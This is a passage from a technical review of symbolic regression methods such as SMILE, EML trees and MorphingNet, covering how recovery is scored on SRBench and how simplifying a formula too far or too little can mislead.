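Montazerin and colleagues tested SMILE on SRBench against 19 other methods. On 119 physics formulas without noise, SMILE came third in recovery, behind PySR and ParFam, which fits broad families of formulas by global optimisation. With noise at 10 per cent of the output's root-mean-square size, SMILE came first. Its recovery rate fell by at most 8 per cent as noise increased, while the rates of PySR and ParFam fell by more than 30 per cent. SMILE took 44 seconds per problem on average, while PySR and ParFam took several hours.

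SMILE tolerates noise better for some formulas than for others. Montazerin and colleagues list eleven example formulas. SMILE recovered all of them without noise, eight at 0.1 per cent noise and four at 10 per cent. The three it missed at 0.1 per cent are the ones that contain an exponential. It was most reliable on products of powers, such as the force between two charges. This fits the method's first step, which searches for power laws.

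SMILE does less well at prediction. It produced fewer formulas with an $R^2$ above 0.999 than the leading methods did. On 57 real data sets, its median $R^2$ was lower than that of several competitors, though its formulas were much shorter. Deeper networks fit the data better but did not recover the true formula more often, because they were harder to prune.

Removing the refitting step from the program lowered recovery on the physics formulas by about 35 per cent, and many runs exceeded the time limit because the rounding step could not simplify badly fitted constants. Removing the pruning step had a similar effect. Removing either rounding or the initial scan lowered recovery by about 15 per cent.

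The predecessor, LIES, showed an even larger effect. Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression*, used the same units except multiplication, which the network had to build from logarithms and exponentials. They rounded tiny constants to zero before refitting and the rest to one decimal place afterwards.

| Version of LIES | Correct form | Wrong form | Out of time |
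|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Without extra samples where errors are large | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Without rounding to zero | 34.4% | 54.5% | 11.1% |
| Without refitting | 20% | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Without the last pruning step | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These figures are biased towards the complete version, because the test used only the 30 of 61 formulas that this version had recovered at least once. Even on these, only 88.9 per cent of runs had an $R^2$ above 0.99, so some formulas had the right form but inaccurate constants. The rounding limit in LIES was 0.1, a hundred times looser than in SMILE.

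### Networks built from one operation

If every weight has to end up as 0 or 1, there is no long list of constants to match. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, found that one operation,

$$\operatorname{eml}(x,y)=e^x-\ln y,$$

can build all the functions of a scientific calculator from the variables and the number 1. For example, $e^x=\operatorname{eml}(x,1)$ and

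$$\ln x=\operatorname{eml}\big(1,\operatorname{eml}(\operatorname{eml}(1,x),1)\big).$$

This makes it possible to train a tree of identical units. Each input to a unit is a mixture $\alpha+\beta x+\gamma f$, where $f$ is the output of the unit below and the three weights add up to 1. Training first fits the data with mixed weights, then pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and finally fixes it there, which leaves an exact formula.

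Odrzywołek ran more than 1,000 trials on noise-free data. From random starting weights, training recovered the formula every time at depth 2, in about a quarter of runs at depths 3 and 4, and in less than 1 per cent at depth 5. At depth 6 it failed in all 448 attempts. Yet when Odrzywołek added random noise to the weights of a correct tree, training returned to the exact solution every time, even at depths 5 and 6. The correct weights are therefore a stable solution that training rarely finds from far away. This seriously limits the method, because Odrzywołek's tree for the product $xy$ already has depth 8.

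The tree's layout matters as much as its depth. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (Gupta and LaGrow, 2026) compared three layouts at depth 3 that differ in where the variables $x$ and $y$ can enter. Depending on the layout, recovery of the same formula ranged from none of 64 runs to all 64. A layout that allows $x$ at every unit can represent every formula that a layout with variables only at the ends can, but it never recovered one formula that the restricted layout recovered in 99.6 per cent of runs. It recovered another formula in every run, compared with 17 per cent of runs for the restricted layout.

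Part of the difference may come from the starting weights, which also differed between layouts. In one case, changing only the starting weights reduced recovery from 84 per cent to zero. Gupta and LaGrow suspect that the operation's uneven slopes also contribute, since training signals grow as they pass through the exponential and usually shrink as they pass through the logarithm. Trees with two equally deep branches failed in all 3,776 runs.

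Most failures occurred when the program rounded the weights. Of 5,376 runs, 77 per cent reached a good fit with mixed weights, but only 32 per cent still fitted well after rounding, and all of those were exactly right. Training several layouts and keeping the formula with the lowest error on held-out data raised recovery from 34 to 50 per cent on three test cases. This method also found the equation for the current through a diode in 28 of 32 runs, although one of the layouts could not represent that equation.

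Free constants make a formula easier to fit, but they are harder to round. Germany, Abdo and Bakarji (2026), in *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators*, gave each unit six adjustable constants and fitted trees of seven units to five curves. The error was below 1 per cent on four of the curves. They then tried to round each constant to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, accepting a change if the loss rose by no more than 30 per cent, and refitted the others. They could round at most 7 of the 42 constants in any tree, never all six in the same unit, and none in the trees for $\tanh(2x)$ and $e^{-x^2}$.

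The trees had matched the curves by adding exponentials and logarithms with arbitrary slopes. Germany and colleagues construct an exact tree for $x^3-x$ with simple constants, but it needs 12 units, too many for a tree of seven. Refitting could not make up for this. It lowered the error for $x^3-x$ from 0.73 to 0.69 per cent and left 35 of the 42 constants without a simple value.

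## How often is the original formula recovered?

To measure recovery, researchers generate data from a known formula, give a method only the data, and compare the formula it returns with the original. The comparison is tricky because the same function can be written in many ways, and a wrong formula can fit the data almost perfectly.

### Scoring the answer

SRBench has two scores for problems with a known formula. The looser one counts "accuracy solutions", which Cava Lab, the group that runs the benchmark, defines as formulas with an $R^2$ above 0.999 on test data. This means the root-mean-square error is below about 3.2 per cent of the output's standard deviation. Wrong formulas can easily meet this threshold. For example, the two-unit tanh network that imitates $x^2$ has an $R^2$ of about 0.9999 on $[-1,1]$.

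The stricter score comes from La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. A result $g$ is a symbolic solution for the original $f$ if it is not just a constant and if either

$$f-g=a\qquad\text{or}\qquad f/g=b\neq0$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. Both $x^2+5$ and $3x^2$ therefore count as solutions for $x^2$. Taken literally, $0.25x^2+0.239x$ does not count as a solution for $0.25x^2+0.24x$, because neither the difference nor the ratio is constant.

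SymPy compares each answer with the original formula, and it can fail to match a correct answer to it. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026) identifies a function through a differential equation that the function satisfies. On SRBench's physics formulas without noise, the method scored 74.1 per cent on the symbolic test, but 90.8 per cent of its answers agreed with the test data to nine decimals. SymPy had failed to reduce some square roots and exact constants to the original form.

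A numerical check avoids this problem if it covers a wide enough range. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formulas at 1,000 random points between −100 and 100, whatever interval the training data was sampled from. An approximation that is accurate only on that interval will usually fail the check. On this benchmark, the numerical and symbolic checks gave the same recovery rates.

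Lowering the accuracy threshold is a worse solution. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) counts any formula with an $R^2$ above 0.99 on noise-free test data as recovered, because SymPy missed too many correct answers. On $[-1,1]$, the best straight line for $\sin x$ has an $R^2$ of 0.998, so this standard would count the line as a recovery of the sine.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses a graded test that suits simplified networks better. A formula is exact if it is accurate and matches the original apart from the values of its constants. A formula with a missing term always fails, but one with extra terms can get a middle grade if removing each extra term changes the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation. That limit is strict enough to rule out the ripple $0.002\sin(9x)$ in the worked example, which would be roughly ten times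 too large.

### SRBench since 2021

The 2021 edition of SRBench has 130 problems with known formulas, 116 from the Feynman lectures on physics and 14 from systems of differential equations in a textbook by Steven Strogatz. La Cava and colleagues ran 14 methods ten times on each problem at four noise levels. They gave every method the mathematical operations that the formulas needed, which a scientist searching for an unknown law could not do.

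Accuracy and exact recovery rates differed widely even without noise. AI Feynman, a program that uses symmetries to split a problem into smaller ones, was accurate on 74 per cent of the problems and exact on 53 per cent. GP-GOMEA, an evolutionary search, was accurate on 71 per cent and exact on 27 per cent. MRGP had the highest accuracy, at 88 per cent, but ranked near the bottom for exact solutions. Operon was accurate on 85 per cent but was also seldom exact.

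Noise affects exact recovery most. AI Feynman's recovery rate on the physics formulas fell to 33.1 per cent at 0.1 per cent noise and to 0.7 per cent at 10 per cent noise. The rate for Irwin and colleagues' method, which needs very precise values, fell from 74.1 to 0.9 per cent at the lowest noise level.

In the 2025 edition, Aldeia and colleagues tested 25 methods on 24 data sets, with 30 runs each. Half of the data sets have no known formula, and the other half concern scientific laws and empirical relationships, mostly with few data points. Only ITEA recovered a known law, Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period.

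One of the failures involves a function that often appears in neural networks. Kepler's third law states that a planet's orbital period grows as the $3/2$ power of its distance $a$ from the Sun. The closest result, after rescaling of the data, was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a-0.56)+0.78.$$

The formula has an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00, but it also has four constants, and the data set has only six rows. On noisier data, such as Hubble's measurements of galaxies, even the true law has an $R^2$ below 1, so a formula with a higher $R^2$ than the true law may just be fitting the noise.

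As of November 2026, the 2025 edition is still current, and two more methods are waiting to be added. In *SRBench*, Cava Lab asks authors to take their baselines from this edition instead of the 2021 tables. However, the new edition has no large set of known formulas, so 2026 papers that report exact-solution rates, such as the one on SMILE, still use the 2021 problems, which developers have been able to study for years.

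Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 secret formulas. With default settings, PySR recovered 29 per cent of them and gplearn, a basic evolutionary search, recovered 5 per cent. Operon and two methods based on neural networks recovered none. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also measured how many subexpressions each result shared with the original. Plain linear regression scored 0.25, close to the 0.28 of one neural method, because a short wrong formula contains fewer wrong parts than a long one.

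### MorphingNet's units

These benchmarks mostly test search methods. The closest test of the rewriting procedure is MorphingNet (Gao and colleagues, October 2026), which trains a network, prunes it, and rewrites what is left.

The network keeps a list of everything it has computed, starting with the scaled inputs. Each layer forms weighted sums of the whole list, passes some of them through units, multiplies others in pairs, and appends all the results to the list. For example, to represent $2x_2\sin x_1+1$, one unit in the first layer approximates $\sin x_1$ and the second layer multiplies it by $x_2$.

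There are two versions of the network. The first uses rational units,

$$\frac{P(z)}{1+Q(z)^2},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials with trainable coefficients. The denominator is never smaller than 1, so the unit cannot divide by zero. It can represent polynomials and $1/(1+z^2)$ exactly, but has to approximate a sine.

The second version uses an exponential of a logarithm,

$$J(z)=\frac{e^{qL(z)}-1}{q},\qquad L(z)=\frac{\log(1+\beta z)}{\beta},\qquad q=\alpha+i\omega,$$

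where $i$ is the square root of −1. The real and imaginary parts of $J$ both join the list. Different values of the three constants give different familiar functions:

| Constants | Shape of the unit |
|---|---|
| $\beta\to0$, $\omega=0$ | Exponential, $(e^{\alpha z}-1)/\alpha$ |
| $\beta\to0$, $\alpha=0$ | Sine and cosine, $\sin(\omega z)/\omega$ and $(1-\cos\omega z)/\omega$ |
| $\beta\to0$, $\alpha$ and $\omega$ not zero | Growing or damped oscillation |
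| $\beta\ne0$, $\omega=0$ | Power of $1+\beta z$ with exponent $\alpha/\beta$ |
| $q\to0$, $\beta\ne0$ | Logarithm, $\log(1+\beta z)/\beta$ |

With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\omega=0$, for example, the unit computes $2(\sqrt{1+z}-1)$. Training can gradually change the unit from one shape to another, so nobody has to choose the functions beforehand. The logarithm needs $1+\beta z$ to be positive, but the program checks this only at sample points. On SRBench, about 3 per cent of these formulas gave infinite or undefined values at some test points.

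### Pruning at many levels

Training starts with 200 steps of ordinary least-squares fitting. A penalty then pushes unneeded weights and units to exactly zero. The delay gives each unit time to become useful before the penalty can remove it.

Some weights end up small but not zero, and it is hard to know which of them matter. Gao and colleagues therefore try eight thresholds for weights and four for whole units. This gives up to 31 pruned versions of each network, and the program refits every one. Among the versions that are accurate enough, it chooses the one with the fewest operations, breaking ties by the fewest constants. If a one-layer network reaches the required accuracy, the program does not train the two- and three-layer networks.

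Trying a full grid of pruning levels takes about three times as much processor time as pruning once at a middle level, but works much better. On 40 noise-free problems, 24 rational networks reached the required accuracy with the full grid and 16 with the single level. The median formula had 36 operations instead of 56. With the exponential-logarithm networks, 24 reached the required accuracy instead of 13, and the median formula had 60 operations instead of 160.

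Noise can also make a worse formula look as good as the best one. If the noise is 0.1 and the best formula has a total error of 0.1005, its error on the underlying signal is only 0.01. A formula with a total error 10 per cent higher has an error on the signal of 0.046. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the noise and subtract it before comparing formulas. At SRBench's highest noise level, this raised the share of accurate rational formulas from 33 to 70 per cent.

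### The rewriting rule

The pruned formula is accurate but still long. The program proposes a shorter replacement for some part of it and refits all the remaining constants together. (As in the worked example, it skips the joint refit if a candidate already passes as proposed.) It accepts the change only if the new formula meets two conditions:

- Its error on held-out data is at most $\max(1.1\,e_0,\;10^{-5})$, where $e_0$ is the error of the original long formula, relative to the scale of the output.
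- It has no more operations and no more constants than before, and fewer of at least one.

Since $e_0$ never changes, the errors of many small rewrites cannot build up. The second condition ensures that every accepted rewrite makes progress.

The most basic rewrite replaces a unit with $A\phi(z)+\gamma z+d$, where $\phi$ comes from a library of functions such as sine, exponential, logarithm, powers and tanh. In the example $2x_2\sin x_1+1$, this turns the rational approximation into a sine plus a small linear part that a later step deletes. Other rewrites combine several units that depend on the same weighted sum, or use eigenvectors to express a quadratic with as few products as possible. Another looks for functions that vary in only two directions, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and tries the forms $g(z_1)+h(z_2)$ and $g(z_1)h(z_2)$. The program repeats the whole sequence until no further rewrite passes,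 up to four times.

### Results on 138 formulas

Gao and colleagues tested the rewriting on noise-free data from four families of formulas. In each family, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are weighted sums of a few inputs. The data sets have 5, 20 or 50 inputs and between 1,000 and a million rows. Lengths in the table are median numbers of operations and constants.

| Original formula | Recovered | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Operon |
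|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a+bu)/(1+cv^2)$ | 36 of 36 | 26 / 175 | 7 / 9 | 16 / 18 |
| $e^{-a(u+1)}\sin(bv+c)$ | 29 of 34 | 26 / 250 | 7 / 8 | 17 / 14 |
| $\sin u+vw$ | 31 of 34 | 15 / 45 | 5 / 11 | 17 / 21 |
| $\operatorname{erf}(u)+c\,J_0(v)$ | 0 of 34 | 21 / 115 | 13 / 23 | 13 / 14 |
| All | 96 of 138 | 23 / 107 | 7 / 10 | 16 / 16 |

The program recovered 96 of the 104 formulas (92 per cent) in the first three families, which use only functions in the library. The longest example described shrank from 92 operations and 1,478 constants to 6 operations and 9 constants.

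The formula with 519 constants, which shrank to $0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$, belongs to the second family. The factor 0.796 corresponds to $e^{-a}$, so $a$ is about 0.23. Only four of the 50 inputs remain: $z_1$ depends on $x_2$, $x_3$ and above all $x_4$, and $z_2$ depends on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.

A formula counts as recovered here if its relative test error is below $10^{-12}$, without a symbolic proof that it matches the original. This test is convincing on noise-free data because even the best approximations had errors of about $6\times10^{-8}$, some 60,000 times the limit. The 138 formulas come from repeated runs on 48 data sets, so they are not 138 independent successes.

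### Why some formulas were missed

Five of the eight misses within the library kept a tanh where the original had an exponential. This is possible because the lower tail of tanh is almost exactly exponential. For example,

$$\frac{e^{12}}{2}\Big(1+\tanh\big(\tfrac{x}{2}-6\big)\Big)=\frac{e^x}{1+e^{x-12}},$$

which stays within 0.00005 of $e^x$ on $[-1,1]$. It is another pair of huge terms that nearly cancel, since $e^{12}/2$ is about 81,000. Replacing the 6 by 8, with the factor in front adjusted to match, makes the error about 55 times smaller.

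The five formulas had errors between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, so most or all of them could pass the accuracy check. One rewrite replaces tanh with an exponential, but only if this cuts the error by at least half. The tanh also has an extra constant, so it can fit a slightly inaccurate unit better than the correct function does.

The procedure is greedy, so an early choice can block a better one later. Gao and colleagues report that changing the order of execution or the last digits of the starting constants can lead to a nearby formula instead of the original. Rewriting takes a median of 215 seconds per formula on one processor core, so one could run it several times and compare the results.

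The fourth family failed because neither of its functions was in the library. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve from statistics, and $J_0$ is a Bessel function, which describes how a drum vibrates. The program returned approximations with errors below $10^{-6}$, compared with about $10^{-4}$ for Operon. These approximations are excellent for prediction, but they don't show that the original formula contained a Bessel function.

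Irwin and colleagues show how much recovery depends on the available functions. On 31 special functions without noise, their method recovered 28, while eight search programs recovered none. In a later test with 132 new targets, their method recovered 50, and PySR recovered 23 with fourteen special functions added to its library.

### Easy targets

The 92 per cent applies to short formulas that suit the method. Two of the three successful families are products of the form $g(z_1)h(z_2)$, which one of the rewrites tests for directly. The recovered formulas have about 5 to 7 operations. In a separate test on physics formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Rewriting may handle long formulas better than PySR because it starts from an accurate formula, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

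The starting networks were also easier to rewrite than most, because their units can already produce ratios, exponentials and sines, or close approximations to them. An ordinary tanh or ReLU network would need more steps, and its training error is usually much larger than $10^{-5}$. It would be useful to test the same rewriting on such networks and on noisy data.

MorphingNet's SRBench tests do include noise, but they measure only accuracy. It had an $R^2$ above 0.999 on 96 to 97 per cent of the 130 problems at the three lower noise levels, while no published method exceeded 88 per cent. At the highest level it scored 70 per cent and Operon 68, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Without noise, the median formula had 59 operations and 216 constants before rewriting. Gao and colleagues give no exact-solution rate for these problems, so we don't know how many of the original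 formulas the rewriting could recover.

### Comparison with other methods

Gao and colleagues also compared MorphingNet with other methods on eight families of problems. The table gives median test errors relative to the scale of the output. Lengths are for the noise-free data.

| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise | Operations / constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet, rational units | 0.000008 | 0.0040 | 30 / 130 |
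| Brush (evolutionary search) | 0.000039 | 0.0065 | 20 / 17 |
| Operon | 0.000097 | 0.0055 | 13 / 16 |
| ParFam | 0.00094 | 0.0045 | 10 / 62 |
| PySR | 0.0024 | 0.0091 | 20 / 13 |
| KAN, with splines | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | – |
| EQL | 0.0095 | 0.024 | 31 / 46 |
| KAN, exported formula | 0.015 | 0.017 | 33 / 34 |

MorphingNet was by far the most accurate without noise, but its formulas had the most constants. With noise, its lead was small. With only eight problems per condition, the order of the closest competitors could easily change.

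When the program replaced the splines in KANs with named functions, the error tripled without noise and doubled with noise. MorphingNet avoids this loss of accuracy because its trained units are already closed-form expressions, so writing out the network does not change its values. Only the later rewriting changes them, and the error bound limits that change.

On the 48 data sets from the recovery test, the rewritten formulas had lower test errors than Operon's in 137 of 138 cases. They had no more operations than Operon's in 127 cases and no more constants in 108. Gao and colleagues do not report how often Operon found the original formula.

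Training time depended mainly on the amount of data. With 1,000 rows, MorphingNet and Operon took about equally long on CPUs, while PySR was 10 to 100 times slower. With a million rows, Operon took a median of 11.8 hours on four CPU threads. MorphingNet took 4.5 minutes with rational units and 6.3 minutes with exponential-logarithm units, but it ran on three GPUs. When MorphingNet ran on CPUs with a million rows, it was about 11 times faster than Operon, based on only two comparisons.

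## What goes wrong when a formula is simplified too far?

A shortened formula can pass its accuracy check and still mislead. A root-mean-square test does not limit the error at any single point. A worst-case test does, but it does not limit errors in the slope or errors that build up when each prediction is computed from the previous one.

### Averages hide local failures

Take this formula on the interval $[0,1]$:

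$$f(x)=x+e^{-10000x}.$$

In $x+e^{-10000x}$ on $[0,1]$, the exponential equals 1 at $x=0$, as much as $x$ contributes at $x=1$, but it falls below 0.01 by $x=0.0005$. Its root-mean-square value is 0.007, so it can be deleted under a root-mean-square tolerance of 0.01, and $x$ alone still has an $R^2$ above 0.999. Checking the largest error on the data may also miss the problem, because with 1,000 randomly placed points there is a 63 per cent chance that none falls where the exponential exceeds 0.01.

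Some error measures make such failures even easier to overlook. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) gives outliers less weight because a network can be very inaccurate where training data are sparse. This makes the main law easier to find, but a real local effect can look just like an outlier and be given less weight too.

Thin layers of this kind occur in fluids. Viscosity hardly matters in most of a fast flow, but it dominates close to a wall, where its small coefficient multiplies a second derivative that can be enormous. In the example, the second derivative at $x=0$ is 100 million, so a coefficient of 0.0001 still produces a term of 10,000.

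Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Balance-Guided Sparse Identification of Multiscale Nonlinear PDEs with Small-coefficient Terms*, found cases where pruning by coefficient size deleted terms like this. They tested SINDy and PDE-FIND, two standard programs that fit a long list of candidate terms to data and repeatedly drop those with small coefficients. On a modified Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, both programs missed a fourth-derivative term with a coefficient of 0.001. Both also failed on the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves, where the dispersion term had a coefficient of 0.000484. Without that term, the front of the starting wave would become vertical at about $t=0.12$, in a simulation that runs to $t=3$.

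Their own method recovered both equations. At each data point, it divides every term's contribution by the largest contribution there, then averages these ratios over all points. It deletes the term with the lowest average, refits, and stops when a deletion more than triples the mean squared error. The averaging undervalues terms that matter at only a few points. A term that dominates at 1 per cent of the points and vanishes elsewhere scores 0.01, so the method deletes it before a term that contributes 2 per cent of the largest contribution everywhere. In clean data, the jump in error would reveal the mistake, but noise could hide the jump.

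### Small terms with steep slopes

Simplifying $x+0.01\sin(50x)$ to $x$ changes the output by at most 0.01, but each differentiation multiplies the deleted term's amplitude by 50. The true slope varies between 0.5 and 1.5, while the simplified formula's slope is 1 everywhere. The second derivative changes by up to 25. If $x$ is time in seconds and the output is a machine part's position in metres, the deleted term is a vibration with an amplitude of one centimetre and an acceleration of up to 25 m/s², about two and a half times that of gravity. An engineer could use the simplified formula to locate the part to within a centimetre, but not to calculate the forces on it.

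Calculating a formula's slopes is safer than guessing them from its appearance. Stoutemyer used Eureqa to approximate an integral whose slope is infinite at both ends of its interval, $x=\pm1$. The resulting formula was accurate to about $3\times10^{-9}$, and its arcsine terms reproduce the infinite slopes very well. Near $x=1$ their combined slope grows like $0.8165/\sqrt{1-x^2}$, and the integral's exact factor is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.8165$. Stoutemyer mistakenly concluded that the formula could not reproduce the infinite slopes, because it had no plain multiple of $\arcsin x$.

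### Errors that build up over time

Many scientific formulas give a rate of change, which a computer applies repeatedly to predict the future, so small errors can accumulate. With suitable units, a frictionless pendulum obeys $\ddot\theta=-\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle in radians and $\ddot\theta$ its angular acceleration. The table shows what happens to a pendulum that swings out to 1 radian when a polynomial replaces the sine.

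| Replacement for $\sin\theta$ | Largest error in the acceleration | Error in the period | Swings until the prediction is half a cycle out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0.159 | −6.2% | 7.5 |
| $\theta-\theta^3/6$ | 0.008 | +0.3% | about 170 |

The cubic meets a worst-case tolerance of 0.01, yet after 170 swings it puts the pendulum on the wrong side.

Deleting the friction term changes the kind of motion. In $\ddot\theta=-\theta-0.008\,\dot\theta$, this term never exceeds 0.008 for swings of up to 1 radian, so the same tolerance allows its deletion. The swings, which friction would shrink by half every 28 cycles, then never shrink.

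Fitting a network to data can reverse the sign of friction in the learned equation. In *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, Lu and Tsai (2025) trained a network on snapshots of a damped pendulum. Its predictions matched the snapshots, but the pendulum's swings grew when Lu and Tsai solved the learned equation with much finer time steps.

The cause was the numerical scheme that turned rates of change into predictions during training. A simpler scheme, implicit Euler, shows the effect. It uses the rate of change at the end of each step. Suppose an oscillation has an angular frequency of 2, loses 5 per cent of its amplitude per unit of time, and is sampled every 0.1 units. Implicit Euler adds damping, so the fitted equation has to grow to match the data. Solved with implicit Euler, it reproduces every sample exactly, but its true solution grows by 16 per cent per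 unit of time. Lu and Tsai recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which preserves the sign of the damping. The same problem can arise in simplification if the refitting step compares simulated paths with data.

### Misreading an accurate formula

A reader may also take an approximation for a law. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a search through all short formulas for the expansion rate $H$ of the universe. The input was the redshift $z$, which measures how far expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. Standard cosmology gives the Friedmann equation,

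$$H^2=H_0^2\big(\Omega_\Lambda+\Omega_m(1+z)^3\big),$$

where $H_0$ is today's rate and the other two constants are the shares of dark energy and matter. For 1,590 supernovae, the search preferred $H^2=\theta_0(1+z)^{1+z}$, by odds of 136 to 1.

The two formulas are nearly the same function at small $z$. If matter makes up a third of the total, both expansions begin with $1+z+z^2$, apart from the constant in front. Their values of $H$ differ by 1.3 per cent at $z=0.5$ and by 9.5 per cent at $z=1$. Desmond concludes that the data are too limited to justify the Friedmann equation's extra length, not that the equation is wrong.

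Another mistake is to call an input irrelevant because it hardly varied. The pressure of a fixed amount of gas is proportional to $T/V$, temperature divided by volume. If the laboratory stays between 293 and 295 kelvin, temperature changes the pressure by only about 0.3 per cent either way, and simplification leaves a constant divided by $V$. This formula is accurate in the laboratory, but at 373 kelvin the pressure would be 27 per cent higher than it predicts. The fermentation formula in KAN-SR's test lost its crowding factor for the same reason.

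Refitting the formula to the data can also make it differ from the network. If the data follow $x^2$ but the network's output is 0.03 too high whenever $x$ exceeds 0.9, the formula $x^2$ does not show that error.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found such gaps in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained transformers on nested brackets and code completion, then simplified the networks' internal values by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on tests of systematic generalisation than on familiar data. In some cases they generalised better than the originals, so they predicted well without describing the network accurately.

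Simplifying a network by keeping only the directions in which its internal values vary most carries a similar risk. In an example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping the top two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

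### Keeping terms that only fit noise

Simplifying too little leaves useless terms in the formula. A useless term almost always lowers the error on the data used for fitting, because least squares adjusts its coefficient to fit some of the noise. With $N$ measurements and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a useless term with root-mean-square value $r$ typically gets a coefficient of about $\sigma/(r\sqrt N)$. For $\sigma=0.1$, $N=100$ and $r=0.001$, this is 10, although the term contributes only 0.01 to the output. *Physics-informed AI and ML-based sparse system identification algorithm for discovery of PDE's* (2024) therefore applies its threshold to the coefficient times $r$.

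Raut, Wilke and Schmidt (2026), in *Towards a data-scale independent regulariser for robust sparse identification of non-linear dynamics*, give a physical example. They recorded a mass oscillating on springs, and separately measured its mass, stiffness and damping. With $s$ for displacement and $v$ for velocity, the acceleration should have been

$$\dot v=-1642s-0.143v.$$

SINDy's standard pruning returned eight terms, including $-218{,}332s^3$. At a displacement of 0.01, this term contributes only 0.2, compared with 15 from the linear one. Raising the threshold further would have deleted terms that belong in the equation. Their own method instead divides each coefficient by its standard error and deletes the least certain terms. It returned

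$$\dot v=-1564s-1.93v.$$

This has the right form, but the damping is more than 13 times the measured value, so the oscillation would lose half its amplitude in 0.7 seconds instead of 9.7. The method also has its own threshold. In their simulated tests, Raut and colleagues searched for a threshold that gave the correct form, which nobody could do for an unknown law.

### How much is an extra term worth?

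Plotting error against length can show where further terms stop helping. The formulas with the lowest error at each length make up the Pareto front. In a noise-free test that Desmond describes, the error fell sharply at a length of seven nodes, where the formula was $0.3989\times0.6065^{x^2}$. This is the normal curve $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ with rounded constants.

Noise makes such a bend harder to find. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, generated 12 data sets in which the true value was always 31, with different amounts of data and noise. PySR's default settings selected a formula more complicated than a constant for all 12. A constant is the shortest possible formula, so it sits at the end of the front, where a rule based on finding a bend can never select it.

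Description length puts error and complexity on one scale. Imagine sending someone the data by sending a formula first and then the errors it leaves. A longer formula takes more information to send but may leave smaller errors, and the best formula minimises the total. Desmond's version, for a formula without fixed whole numbers, is

$$L=-\ln\hat{\mathcal L}+k\ln n+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\tfrac12\ln I_{ii}+\ln|\theta_i|\right)-\frac p2\ln3.$$

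The first term measures the misfit, where $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the likelihood of the data with the best constants. The second is the length needed to encode the structure, which has $k$ nodes and $n$ different symbols. The rest is the length needed to encode the $p$ constants $\theta_i$. If the data determine each constant independently, $I_{ii}=1/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is its standard error, so more precise constants take more length to encode. Lengths are in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

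For example, suppose the data follow $ax+bx^2$ on $[-1,1]$ with noise of 0.1. Adding the quadratic term to $ax$ raises the number of nodes from 3 to 8 and the number of different symbols from 3 to 5, if squaring counts as one function. The structure then takes 9.6 more nats to describe. The table compares the smallest $b$ worth keeping under three rules. The second rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\ln N$ nats for each constant.

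| Rule | Smallest $b$, 100 measurements | Smallest $b$, 10,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions on average | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| BIC | 0.048 | 0.0068 |
| Description length | 0.10 | 0.010 |

With 100 measurements and $b=0.05$, the first two rules keep the term and description length drops it. The first rule is the right choice if only predictions matter. Description length requires the strongest evidence, which suits a formula that people will read as a law. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) criticizes BIC because BIC counts constants but ignores the rest of the formula's structure. More data lower every threshold, and *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) notes that stronger data give accuracy more weight in description length.

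The result still depends on the complexity penalty given to each symbol. Desmond's search for a formula for the field that may have driven the universe's earliest expansion had only three measured numbers to fit. It returned $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi)))$, which is short but hardly readable. When the penalties were based on published theories, one version of the search returned $\theta_0(\theta_1+(\ln\phi)^2)$ instead.

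Held-out data provide a simpler test, but a weak one for small terms. In the example with $b=0.05$, dropping the quadratic term raises the expected squared error by 0.0005, from 0.0100 to 0.0105. On 100 held-out points, chance alone typically changes this difference by 0.00045, which is almost as large as the increase itself.

Noise also limits how tight the tolerance can usefully be. A formula's error against noisy measurements cannot reliably fall below the noise level $\sigma$, and a formula that gets below it on the training data has started to fit noise. Even if the form is exactly right, $p$ fitted constants leave a typical error of about $\sigma\sqrt{p/N}$ on the true curve. With two constants, 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, this error is 0.014, so a tighter tolerance brings no real gain if the aim is to recover a law. This limit does not apply if the aim is to describe the network,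 because its outputs have no noise.

If $\sigma$ is unknown, it can be estimated from the data. Gao and colleagues fit a linear function to at least 20 nearest neighbours of each data point and measure how far the point lies from that function. They then correct for the error of the local fit. The estimate is too high where the true curve bends sharply, so they ignore it if it is more than 1.5 times the best formula's error.

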